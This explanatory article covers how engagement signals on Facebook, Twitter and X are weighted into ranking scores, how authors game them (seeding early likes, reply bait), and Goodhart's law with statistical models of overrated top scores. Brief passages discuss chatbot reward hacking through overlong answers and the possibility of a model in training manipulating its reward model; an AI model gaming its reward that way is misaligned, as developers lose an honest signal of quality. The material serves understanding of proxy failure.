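# How engagement metrics are gamed: user signals as proxies for value

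## How user signals are combined into one score

Social media platforms, forums and chatbot makers record what their users do, such as likes, replies, shares, reports, time spent watching and the next message in a chat. Each recorded action is a user signal, and the favourable ones together make up engagement. The designers' intended objective is different, such as posts that people find worth their time or answers that solve a problem. They can rarely observe that objective directly, so they use a measurable proxy, usually an aggregate score that adds up many signals. Ranking systems, authors, sellers of fake likes and models in training may then game the metric, which means raising the score in ways that do nothing for the objective.

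A post can draw heavy engagement without winning approval. In April 2017 security officers dragged a passenger off a full United Express flight in Chicago, and the chief executive increased the outrage by apologising for having to "re-accommodate" customers (Fortune, 2017). One tweet from the affair drew 66,000 replies, against 22,000 retweets and 7,700 likes. In *How to find out how well you use Twitter*, Hosie (2017) used it to explain what Twitter users called "the ratio", the idea that two replies for every retweet meant the poster had done something wrong, unless the poster had asked for replies. Minot, Arnold and colleagues (2020) applied the idea in *Ratioing the President*. They found that Barack Obama's tweets consistently earned more retweets per reply than Donald Trump's, and took this as a sign that Trump's were more often controversial.

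Anyone can see from United's three numbers that the crowd is angry, but a formula that adds points for every kind of engagement scores them as a success.

### From actions to a ranking

Platforms make their money from advertising and want users to stay, but Lasser and Poechhacker (2025) explain in *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* that this aim is too broad to help in choosing which post to show next. Platforms therefore rely on engagement, such as likes and shares, which is tied to individual posts and predicts fairly well how long a user will stay.

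*How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) describes how Facebook ranks posts. Each of its more than two billion users has over a thousand posts waiting. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500, and heavier models then estimate how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways, such as liking it or commenting on it. These estimates can rank posts differently. For example, someone may be more likely to like a friend's running video but more likely to comment on an article about the Milky Way. Facebook therefore combines the estimates into one number, which is meant to represent "long-term value". To help decide how much each estimate should count, it surveys users about which posts were worth their time.

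X (2026) gives the same recipe in the description of its For You feed. Its model predicts fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, pausing on a post, muting the author and reporting. In general form, the score of post p for user u is

score(u, p) = w₁ · P(a₁ | u, p) + w₂ · P(a₂ | u, p) + … + wₙ · P(aₙ | u, p)

Here P(aᵢ | u, p) is the estimated probability that user u takes action aᵢ after seeing post p, and wᵢ is the weight of that action. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. The platform sorts the posts by score, with some adjustments. For example, X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author.

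In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. An infuriating political post has a 2% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a report. It scores 0.02 + 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.37 and ranks above the photo, although the user is only one-fifth as likely to like it.

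The weights multiply predictions about one viewer, not totals of what other people have already done. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a commentary on X's code, corrects the popular misreading that a large negative weight on reports lets one report cancel hundreds of likes. Past behaviour affects the score indirectly, because the models learn their predictions from it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, stressed this in his Knight First Amendment Institute analysis of Twitter's 2023 code release. The score affects reach through a feedback loop between users and the algorithm, so doubling a post's score may bring it more or less than double the audience.

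*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that American X users professed with the values expressed in the posts they reacted to. Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched a user's values. Replies matched much less closely, and Democrats' replies leaned slightly toward posts that conflicted with their values. Only 6.8% of the engagement events were replies, but X weights predicted replies heavily. The researchers therefore suggest a feedback loop in which a user argues with a post, the model predicts that the user will reply to similar posts, and the feed shows more of them.

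Their study was observational and did not test the mechanism causally, but the mechanism has some support from inside the company. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait and that X knew angry replies were bringing people more of it. Bier added that X had since changed the ranking.

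### What platforms read into the signals

Because a new post has no history, some platforms use early engagement, the signals that arrive soon after publication, to predict how a wider audience will respond. This sometimes works, because the first readers find the post useful and say so. But an author can also arrange for friends or hired accounts to like the post within minutes, and those likes don't help predict how a wider audience will respond.

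Platforms treat replies as conversation, and conversation as a sign of interest. But a post asking neighbours to recommend a reliable plumber may get forty replies, and so may a post calling all plumbers thieves. Michael Bernstein, the senior author of the X study, explains the mistake in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026): people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and platforms interpret both as a desire for more. A lack of replies is also ambiguous, because readers may have been bored or may have had nothing to add.

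Follow-ups, meaning later comments in a thread or a user's next message to a chatbot, suggest lasting interest but are an ambiguous sign of value. Facebook will consider showing a user a post again if it has since set off "an interesting conversation" among the user's friends, according to Lada and colleagues. Those friends may be planning a trip or continuing a quarrel. Follow-ups to a chatbot are even more ambiguous. A student may send another message to start the next topic after understanding an explanation, or to ask again after getting a muddled one.

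### Reward models

Chatbot makers face a similar difficulty, and they commonly address it with a reward model. Human raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will approve of. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the model rates highly. The reward model's rating, like a platform's score, is a prediction of human reactions that an optimiser tries to increase. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives length as an example of how this can go wrong. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, the reward model may learn to rate answers higher just for being longer, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

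Feed ranking differs from chatbot training in that a ranker chooses among existing posts, and the people who write them adapt to it, whereas training changes the model that writes the answers. People who post often have to guess at the ranker's weights. Twitter published them in 2023, but X left them out of a later code release "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. Chatbot training can work without giving the chatbot access to the reward model's internals, because it repeatedly scores the chatbot's attempts and reinforces those that score well. The two systems also collect data differently. A feed's users produce new training examples whenever they scroll, in response to posts the ranker picked, while raters judge chatbot answers on request, and a reward model can stay fixed until the developer collects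 another batch. Raters are also asked about quality, whereas a user typing an angry reply is not. Much of this contrast disappears when developers train chatbots directly on ordinary users' reactions.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The general principle is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about university audits in 1997. Goodhart may not have been the first to notice the problem. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives priority to the social scientist Donald Campbell, who noted it independently.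 Campbell observed that the more a society uses an indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it.

Goodhart's law is a loose adage that covers several different mechanisms. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) imagine a regulator (here, the platform) with a true goal G that it cannot fully observe and a metric M that it can. The regulator accepts only states of the world in which M reaches some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising M makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse. They distinguish four ways this can happen, which often occur together.

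Regressional failure is the mildest kind. If the score M equals quality G plus random noise, a high score reflects both quality and luck. The day's top-scoring post is probably good, but a popular account may also have happened to see it early, so on average such a post is less good than its score implies. Every inexact metric has this problem. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online critique, argues that Goodhart's law is about things going unexpectedly wrong, so irreducible error of this sort is beside the point. The objection has some force for feeds, because if noise is the only problem, the highest-scoring post is still the best choice.

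Extremal failure is more serious, because the highest scores fall where the usual relationship no longer holds. Among posts with five, twenty or fifty replies, more replies may well mean more interest. United's 66,000 replies came from a different kind of event, and ordinary posts are little help in interpreting them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI systems that are part of the world they act in, compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

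Selection alone can produce both of these failures, but causal failure requires the platform to intervene. Suppose that close friendships make people reply to one another and enjoy their feeds. Replies and enjoyment then rise and fall together, and a product team that notices may try to raise replies directly by adding a row of ready-made responses under every post. Replies go up, but friendships are no closer and people enjoy their feeds no more than before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also puts the overlong chatbot answers in this class.

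Adversarial failure involves a second party with its own aims. An author who wants an audience learns that replies bring reach and starts writing reply bait, such as an obvious mistake for readers to correct or a hint so vague that they have to ask what it means. Manheim and Garrabrant use a separate category, the cobra effect, for cases where the regulator created the motive, as a platform does if it pays authors for engagement. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. A model in training could in principle also be the second party, by actively manipulating its reward model. *Scaling Laws* considered this possibility in 2022 and judged the models in its experiments too weak to do this.

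### Poor proxies, selection and gaming

Complaints about engagement often run together three situations that call for different repairs.

A proxy can be poor even when nobody exploits it. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished the posts that tend to draw engagement from the posts they thought an ideal feed should put first, a gap that can arise without cheating or a ranking algorithm. United's tweet is another example, since there is no sign that the airline wanted 66,000 replies. A poor proxy may still carry information. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* calls engagement data a valuable signal of users' interests, and notes that proposals to give a larger role to stated preferences (what users say they want) typically do not aim to discard it.

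A proxy that works tolerably well on average can be less reliable among the posts it ranks highest. Across a thousand posts by people who aren't trying to game the ranking, replies may track value reasonably well. But the ten posts with the highest scores will still include more than their share of flukes and quarrels, because a large error in a post's favour is one way to reach the top. The harm depends on how the errors are distributed. In the simple model of *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors have only a very weak effect. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so a higher score in that group tends to mean a worse post.

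Gaming starts when someone changes what they produce to raise the score in ways that do not advance the objective. In principle, gaming, a poor proxy and selection each leave a different pattern in the data. A poor proxy correlates weakly with value even in a random sample of posts. When selection is the problem, the correlation holds in a random sample but is weaker among posts at the top of the feed. With gaming, the correlation weakens over time, after authors learn what counts. Better signals help a poor proxy, and discounting extreme scores helps against selection, but authors who game one formula can study its replacement.

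In real cases, accident and intent are seldom easy to separate. A clumsy post angers its readers, the ranking system promotes it because of the replies, and a week later someone else writes a clumsy post on purpose. It can also be hard for an outsider to tell whether someone acted on purpose. An author who happens to be provocative, gains followers and keeps writing that way has adapted to the score without planning to. A chatbot can do the same in training, whether or not it has anything that amounts to a plan.

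## What published code and leaked documents show about signal weights

Platforms usually keep their weights secret, but three sets have become public. Leaked documents revealed the points Facebook assigned to each kind of interaction in 2018. Twitter published its weights in 2023. The company, renamed X that July, published a new set in August 2026 and has since changed several of them. In all three sets, a reply or comment counts far more than a like.

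### Facebook's points for interaction

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that got friends and family talking. Internally, the company turned that aim into a score for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The formula became public in 2021, when The Wall Street Journal and then The Washington Post reported on internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises the Post's account of how the formula's weights changed over the years.

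According to the Journal, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a substantial comment, a private message or a reshare with text earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points depending on whether the users were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Comments presumably earned more than likes because they take more effort, but a long insult earned the same 30 points as a long reminiscence.

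Facebook's own data scientists warned that the change was having unhealthy effects on politics and news. They wrote that publishers and political parties were reorienting their posts toward outrage. The Journal quoted an internal report on one party in Poland, whose social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative and attributed the shift to the new algorithm. The figures are only the team's estimate, but its explanation is rare evidence of intent, which observers usually have to guess from the posts.

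By 2020, Facebook was using MSI, its proxy for value, to judge whether to correct that same proxy. That year, staff proposed to stop boosting posts that its system predicted people would reshare in long chains. Facebook did this for civic and health topics. According to an internal account that the Journal published, Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other topics if it would materially reduce MSI.

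The angry reaction has the best-documented history of any weight. The Post reported that from 2017 every emoji reaction counted as much as five likes. One employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and in 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. That September it set the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. Facebook found internally that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content and were as active as before, which suggests it had not needed to reward anger to keep people on the site.

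### Twitter's weights in 2023

On 31 March 2023 Twitter published much of its recommendation code. Arvind Narayanan, in a Knight First Amendment Institute analysis, calls this the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula. Twitter released the weights in a file separate from the code because it adjusted them so often.

OpenTweet's blog lists the weights in Twitter's algorithm: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the tweet's author answers. A mute, block or request to see less had a weight of −74, and a report −369. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a separate reading of the code, gives the same figures for likes and replies. A reply therefore weighed the same as 27 likes, and a reply that the author answered weighed the same as 150.

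The last of these weights gave authors unusual control over their posts' scores. Suppose a viewer has a 2% chance of replying to a post. If its author answers one reply in ten, the chance of an answered reply is 0.2%, which adds 75 × 0.002 = 0.15 to the score. If the author answers every reply, and the model has learned this habit, the term rises to 75 × 0.02 = 1.5. That increase of 1.35 is more than a like could ever add, although readers think no better of the post. The formula also gives a useful answer the same weight as a thumbs-up left under every comment.

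Some early accounts of the release give different numbers. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported that a reply was worth 27 retweets, twice the later figure of 13.5. Twitter probably revised the file in between, and Narayanan noted that it had already changed once since the release. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* describes a similar correction. After users found that a like was weighted above a retweet, Twitter's engineers said those weights dated from Jack Dorsey's time as chief executive and replaced them on GitHub. The best available figure for the revised file is 13.5, but ratios copied in the first days may come from an older version.

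### X's weights in 2026

X then switched to a new system. Its first code release of 2026, on 20 January, left out the weights. According to PPC Land, the documentation stated that X had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and relied on a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, to predict each user's next actions from their history. X's staff still chose how much each predicted action should count. X published these weights on 13 August, in a release that made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

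Several readers found the same figures in the August file, including Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report on a Russian security news site, and the marketing agency Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, relays a matching list of the main positive weights from Business Insider. For December, the best reading is *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by the X user ThePeterMick, who goes through each release with the help of the chatbot Claude. In the table, a dash means the reading gives no separate figure.

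| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 | X, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | – | – |
| Reply to a mutual follow's post | – | 20 | 20 |
| Copying the link to share it | – | 20 | 20 |
| Sending the post by direct message | – | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | – | 4 | 4 |
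| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −74 | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | −74 | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

The weight of 20 for a mutual follow (someone who follows the user back) is the ordinary 5 for a reply plus a bonus of 15. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the bonus applies only to original posts and multiplies only the predicted chance of a reply. A close friend whose posts the user reads without replying gains almost nothing from it. X was also trying to help friends find each other in other ways. In *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, Moon (2026) reported in July that X would boost users' replies in their friends' comment sections.

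The weight on "not interested" changed most often between August and December. It went from −43.2 to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in the latest release. The first two changes each increased its magnitude by exactly 10%, which looks more like manual adjustment than a statistical estimate.

The latest step made the penalty heavier than in November, as ThePeterMick reports, but relative to a like it was still lighter than in August. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect the order of posts, since doubling all of them would change nothing. Many commentators had dismissed likes in August, but the weight of a like rose by 42% between August and December. "Not interested" weighed as much as 86 likes in August and 79 in December. Over the same period, a report fell from 468 likes to about 330, and a copied link from 40 to 28.

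In October Elon Musk, X's owner, announced two changes to the ranking. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* described them as a move away from relying mainly on signals such as likes, reposts and replies. But likes and replies to mutual follows kept the same weights in December's code. The thread does not restate the weight of an ordinary reply. It may still be 5, which would be consistent with the unchanged total of 20 for mutual follows.

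### Scoring two posts

Suppose two posts compete for a place in one user's feed. Post A is pleasant and post B is provocative. The model gives A a 5% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, and gives B a 2% chance of each. With the August weights, and leaving out all other actions, the scores are

A: 0.5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.005 = 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.05

B: 0.5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11

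B wins easily, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. Now suppose the model also sees a 0.05% chance, or one in 2,000, that the user will report B:

B: 0.11 − 234 × 0.0005 = 0.11 − 0.117 = −0.007

X compresses negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, below every post whose score was not negative, so B drops behind A and almost every other post.

The result depends on the chance of a report, a very small number that the model has to estimate from rare events. B falls behind A once that chance passes about one in 3,900. If the model underestimates it at one in 5,000, B scores 0.063 and stays ahead.

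The weights matter as much as the predictions. With Twitter's 2023 weights, A would score 0.0925 and B would score 0.0955, even with the one-in-2,000 chance of a report, so B, the provocative post, would narrowly win. B also wins under the August weights if both authors are mutual follows, because replies then count 20, giving A 0.125 and B 0.293. A bonus meant to bring friends together can thus outweigh the penalty for a post's predicted chance of being reported.

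X also adjusts the scores and reorders the posts before it builds the feed. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. If an author has several candidate posts, the first keeps its full score, the second 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth 34%, and the share never falls below 25%. These figures, from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of the author's posts already placed. A final step spaces out similar posts. These adjustments would not lift A above B in the first version of the example. Even if B came from a stranger and A from a followed account, B would score 0.0825.

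One of the smallest weights in the August file could have a large effect. X adds 0.004 for each second that it expects the user to spend on a post. Taken at face value, ten seconds add 0.04, nearly as much as A's entire score, and thirty seconds add more than B earned from likes and replies together. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns against treating this as an exchange rate, because X may rescale the predicted time before using it. In 2023, Narayanan welcomed the fact that Twitter's formula had no such term, because he thought optimising for it amplifies "trashy content" that people cannot help staring at.

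### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

A simpler interpretation spread within hours of the August release. Malk wrote in the thread *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that "One report can destroy your entire post" and that a shared link was worth 40 likes. Others divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The claim spread so widely that X's engineers added a long comment to the code the next day to correct it.

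The weights multiply predictions about what a single viewer will do, so it is a mistake to treat them as points for past actions. A post with 468 likes and one report has no fixed score. It may score well for a viewer who enjoys such posts and badly for one who tends to report them.

The second mistake is to ignore how rare reports are. According to X's comment, as Antipov describes it, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If an average viewer has a 3% chance of liking a post, the chance of a report is below 0.003%. The predicted like adds 0.015 to the score, and the predicted report subtracts at most about 0.007. Across the platform, predicted reports therefore subtract less than half of what predicted likes add. Without a large weight, reports would barely affect the score. Post B is an extreme case because its chance of a report is one-fortieth of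 its chance of a like, which is at least 25 times the average ratio.

Rarity also makes the positive weights harder to interpret. Foreground Digital cites a comment in the file explaining that each weight reflects both how much X values an action and how often people take it. If users like forty posts for every link they copy, then likes, with a weight of 0.5, and copied links, with a weight of 20, contribute equally to the average score. A reader needs the frequencies as well as the weights to work out which actions most affect the ranking.

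In the study of X by Epstein and colleagues, 6.8% of engagement events were replies. Even if all the other events had been likes, the August weights would give replies 6.8 × 5 = 34 points per 100 events and likes 93.2 × 0.5 = 46.6. Replies therefore carry at least 73% as much total weight as likes, so their high weight makes up for most, if not all, of their rarity. This estimate is rough because the sample was small compared with X's whole population, and its users may reply more or less than most.

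### How inflated counts still help

If the sum has no term for past likes, buying 1,000 likes does not add 500 points to it. Fake engagement can still enter the system in at least three ways.

Fake engagement can enter through the training data, since the model learns to predict people's behavior from past account activity. Antipov, citing X's comments, reports that a reaction mainly affects what the system recommends to people who behave similarly. By that logic, a thousand fake accounts that only like their clients' posts would teach the model mostly about fake accounts. Accounts that pass for gardeners or football fans would do more damage, because real gardeners and football fans behave like them.

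The same comments are meant to reassure people who fear mass reporting. X counts a negative reaction for ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed, so coordinated reports from a group that opened the post through a chat link should not have the same effect. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports could still influence training or X's moderation systems, which work outside the formula.

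Authors can also game retrieval, the stage that collects a few thousand posts for each request. These are the only posts the ranker scores. According to ThePeterMick, a post's first like and its 32nd each open another path by which strangers can find it. At this stage, the 32nd like therefore helps a post more than the next hundred do. Members of a few group chats could supply 32 likes, so an author wouldn't need a professional seller.

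The most direct opening for gaming is the slot that X reserves for new posts. The model has little data on posts that few people have seen, so X shows some of them to strangers to see how they perform. In August the scheme covered posts that were at most a day old, had fewer than 1,000 views and came from authors with fewer than 1,000 followers. The system could lift one such post to around 15th or 16th place in a feed. The code also included an optional method for choosing that post, off by default, that favoured candidates with promising like rates but still gave uncertain ones a chance.

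By December the scheme had become wider and faster. In ThePeterMick's reading, it now covers authors with up to 50,000 followers, lasts for a post's first two hours or first 200 views, and uses early likes to decide which post to try. A few requested likes can distort that choice. If a post gets six unsolicited likes in its first 200 views, its like rate is 3%. If ten friends then open it and like it on request, it has 16 likes in 210 views, or 7.6%, and looks more than twice as good. The same ten likes would barely change the rate on a post with 50,000 views, and by then the system no longer needs early likes.

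X has also built a rule that would use counts directly, but has left it switched off. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post drew more than seven reposts for every 100 likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X labels this pattern "negativity" in the code. If X turned the rule on, a hostile group could try to bury a post by reposting it.

The weights give authors a reason to write whatever the model predicts people will act on, which is a different kind of gaming. Foreground Digital advised its readers to aim for copied links, arguing that nobody can beg for one. Yet by December the code referred to a check for "copy link bait", which suggests that people had tried to beg for copied links or that X expected them to.

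### What the code leaves out

Knowing a ranker's weights is not enough to know how they affect people. Twitter's 2023 code, for example, multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by two to four, but Narayanan pointed out that only Twitter could know how this affected their audience, and only if it had run an experiment. The Facebook leak was more informative about effects than either code release because it included the company's own findings about what happened when a weight changed.

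The formula also depends on predictions that outsiders cannot reproduce. "You can't learn much from this release in and of itself", Sol Messing of CSMaP wrote in 2023, because the model's features, parameters and data were missing. Narayanan considered the data much more important than the code, since two algorithms trained on the same data generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two datasets.

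X's move to a single learned model makes this problem larger. *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, includes the argument that Musk no longer needs programmers to write a political slant into the algorithm, because the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. Nobody could confirm or refute this from the January code, because whatever the model had learned came from its training and was not written in the code.

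The August release went further than Twitter's had. It included the code that X uses to train and run the model, along with artificial data for experiments. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that people outside the company could run the ranker. That helps engineers find errors. But a model trained on artificial data reflects the behavior of artificial users, so engineers can't use it to tell whether X's own model predicts that a particular person will reply angrily to post B.

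Some settings are missing from the public code or vary between users. ThePeterMick found labels that can remove the reply points from reply bait, but the public code did not include the final switch that activates them, and ThePeterMick could only guess that it was on. Antipov notes that some settings for the new-post slot depend on a user's experimental group. Two people could be using different versions of the algorithm on the same day, with neither version matching the published defaults.

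Outsiders have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, reports that Coleman wants people to audit and criticise the code, and that some unnamed researchers saw it before its release. Readers on Slashdot were unconvinced. One expected the general code to be genuine but doubted that X would disclose every control it had over the live system. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk had promised in July to invite outside reviewers to check that the published code matches the live system. The two can differ without bad faith. By Twitter's own account, the first weights people found in its 2023 release were left over from a system it no longer used.

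## Statistical theory: why the top-scoring item is overrated

Even if X runs exactly the code it publishes and no author writes to raise the score, the post at the top of a feed is worth less on average than its score implies. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and a simple model shows how much value is lost.

### The best of 1,000 items

Suppose that each item's score is

U = V + E

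where V is the item's value to the user and E is everything else that moved the score, such as luck in who saw the item first. Value and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An average item therefore has a value of 0, and an item with a value of 1 is better than 84% of the others.

Take all the items with some particular score u. For each of them, value and error add up to u, so their average value and average error also add up to u. Value and error have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so the two averages must be equal. In symbols, with E[ ] meaning an average,

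E[V | U = u] = u/2

If value (V) and error (E) have different variances, value accounts on average for a fraction Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)) of the score. With a value variance of 1 and an error variance of 3, that fraction is a quarter.

Suppose a platform shows the item with the highest score out of 1,000. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. Scores have a variance of 2, so they are √2 times as spread out, and the top score averages about 4.58. The expected value of that item is half its score, or 2.29. If the platform could measure value directly, it would pick an item worth about 3.24 on average.

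Ranking by the score is still well worth doing, since an item with a value of 2.29 is better than about 99% of the pool. A longer list of candidates also helps, because the platform gets 71% of the value it could have had whether it chooses from ten items or a million.

Halving every score would correct the exaggeration but leave the same item on top. Discounting changes the order only when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose two posts both score 4, but the error variance is 1 for an established post and 3 for a new one with a handful of early likes. The expected value is then 2 for the established post and 1 for the new one.

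### Errors with heavier tails

Very large normally distributed errors are so rare that a very high score requires some real value. An item with a value of 0 and an error of 4.58 is about 190 times rarer than one with a value of 2.29 and an error of 2.29.

This protection disappears if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a selector that accepts only items above a threshold score and keeps raising that threshold. If the error is independent of value and its tail is sufficiently heavier, the average value of the accepted items approaches the average of the whole pool. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, the average value of the accepted items grows without limit.

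In an invented example, one item in 1,000 has an error drawn from a power law, and this error is large enough to lift the item above every ordinary item, whatever its value. The other items have normally distributed errors, as before. The table gives the approximate expected value of the top scorer.

| Items to choose from | Value seen directly | Normal errors | Normal errors with rare giants |
|---|---|---|---|
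| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | about 0 |

A designer who tested this score on batches of ten would see almost nothing wrong, because only one batch in a hundred would contain a giant error. Among 10,000 items, a giant error is almost certain, and the top-scoring item is no better than a random one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In the last column, further optimisation does harm between 100 and 10,000 items and is useless after that.

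Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents this kind of failure. By that reasoning, X gains some protection from scoring predicted probabilities. These cannot exceed 1, so the predicted chance of an ordinary reply can add at most 5, its weight, to a post's score. If the score used raw counts, it would have no upper limit, and a post like United's, with 66,000 replies, could outrank everything else.

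### Errors that depend on value

A ceiling does not help if errors tend to favour bad posts, as they would if insulting readers brought in replies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that is the same for every post is harmless because it does not change their order. The harm depends on how the error varies with a post's value.

Suppose the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2, twice that of value. If they are independent of value, the top-scoring of 1,000 items has an expected value of 1.45. If their correlation with value is −0.5, the errors cancel out value's effect on the score, so the score contains no information about value and the expected value is 0 however many items there are. At −0.8, the expected value falls to −1.45, which is lower than about 93% of the pool. A positive correlation helps the platform because the errors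 then tend to raise the scores of good items.

With normal distributions, more selection moves value steadily in one direction or not at all. Other kinds of dependence can make it rise and then fall. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, posts of middling value, between −1 and 1, have errors with a variance of 4, and all other posts have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value. Yet among posts that score 4, middling ones outnumber excellent ones by about 150 to 1. Average value is about 0.9 for posts that score 2 and only 0.3 for posts that score 4. At still higher scores it creeps up towards 1, the top of the middling range, and never goes beyond it. (The paper gives the limit as 0, which appears to be a slip.)

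### Scores that leave something out

A score can also fail without noise, by omitting something users care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a feed whose four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The feed's overall value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes' values cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, but engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The platform includes only revenue and engagement quality in its score.

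Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The platform raises the pair it measures, which lowers the other pair. At first the total rises, because the measured pair gains more than the other pair loses, and it peaks at 20 when all four reach 5. When the measured pair reaches 7 and the other pair falls to 1, the total is back to 16. If no attribute can go below 0, the process ends with the measured pair at 7.07 each, the others at 0 and a total of 14.1, lower than at the start. The platform's own score, which counts only the measured pair, has risen throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

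Under certain conditions, optimising any fixed score that omits an attribute people value provably makes them worse off eventually, whatever the method of optimisation. One condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The other is that an omitted attribute can fall so low that the loss outweighs the gains. The argument also depends on a trade-off between what the score measures and what it omits. If the number of replies to a post had nothing to do with its effect on the community, choosing posts by replies would leave well-being unchanged. Authors who adapt to a ranking can create such trade-offs in the pool of items being ranked. In Gao, Su and colleagues' simulation *CHASE* (2026), the profile of a winning document became a weaker guide to quality in all six subject areas.

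Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that a partial score improves outcomes for a while if it contains the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, and if the optimiser reduces the others only when this raises the score. The designer then has to revise the score before the omitted attributes start to matter more by that measure.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the argument to very capable AI systems that pursue a fixed goal defined by outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, an agent that acts at random is safer than one that expertly pursues a slightly wrong goal, because causing a catastrophe takes competence. To make the goal safe, its designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe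 and still produces something valuable, much as stopping at 20 would in the feed.

### Overoptimisation of reward models

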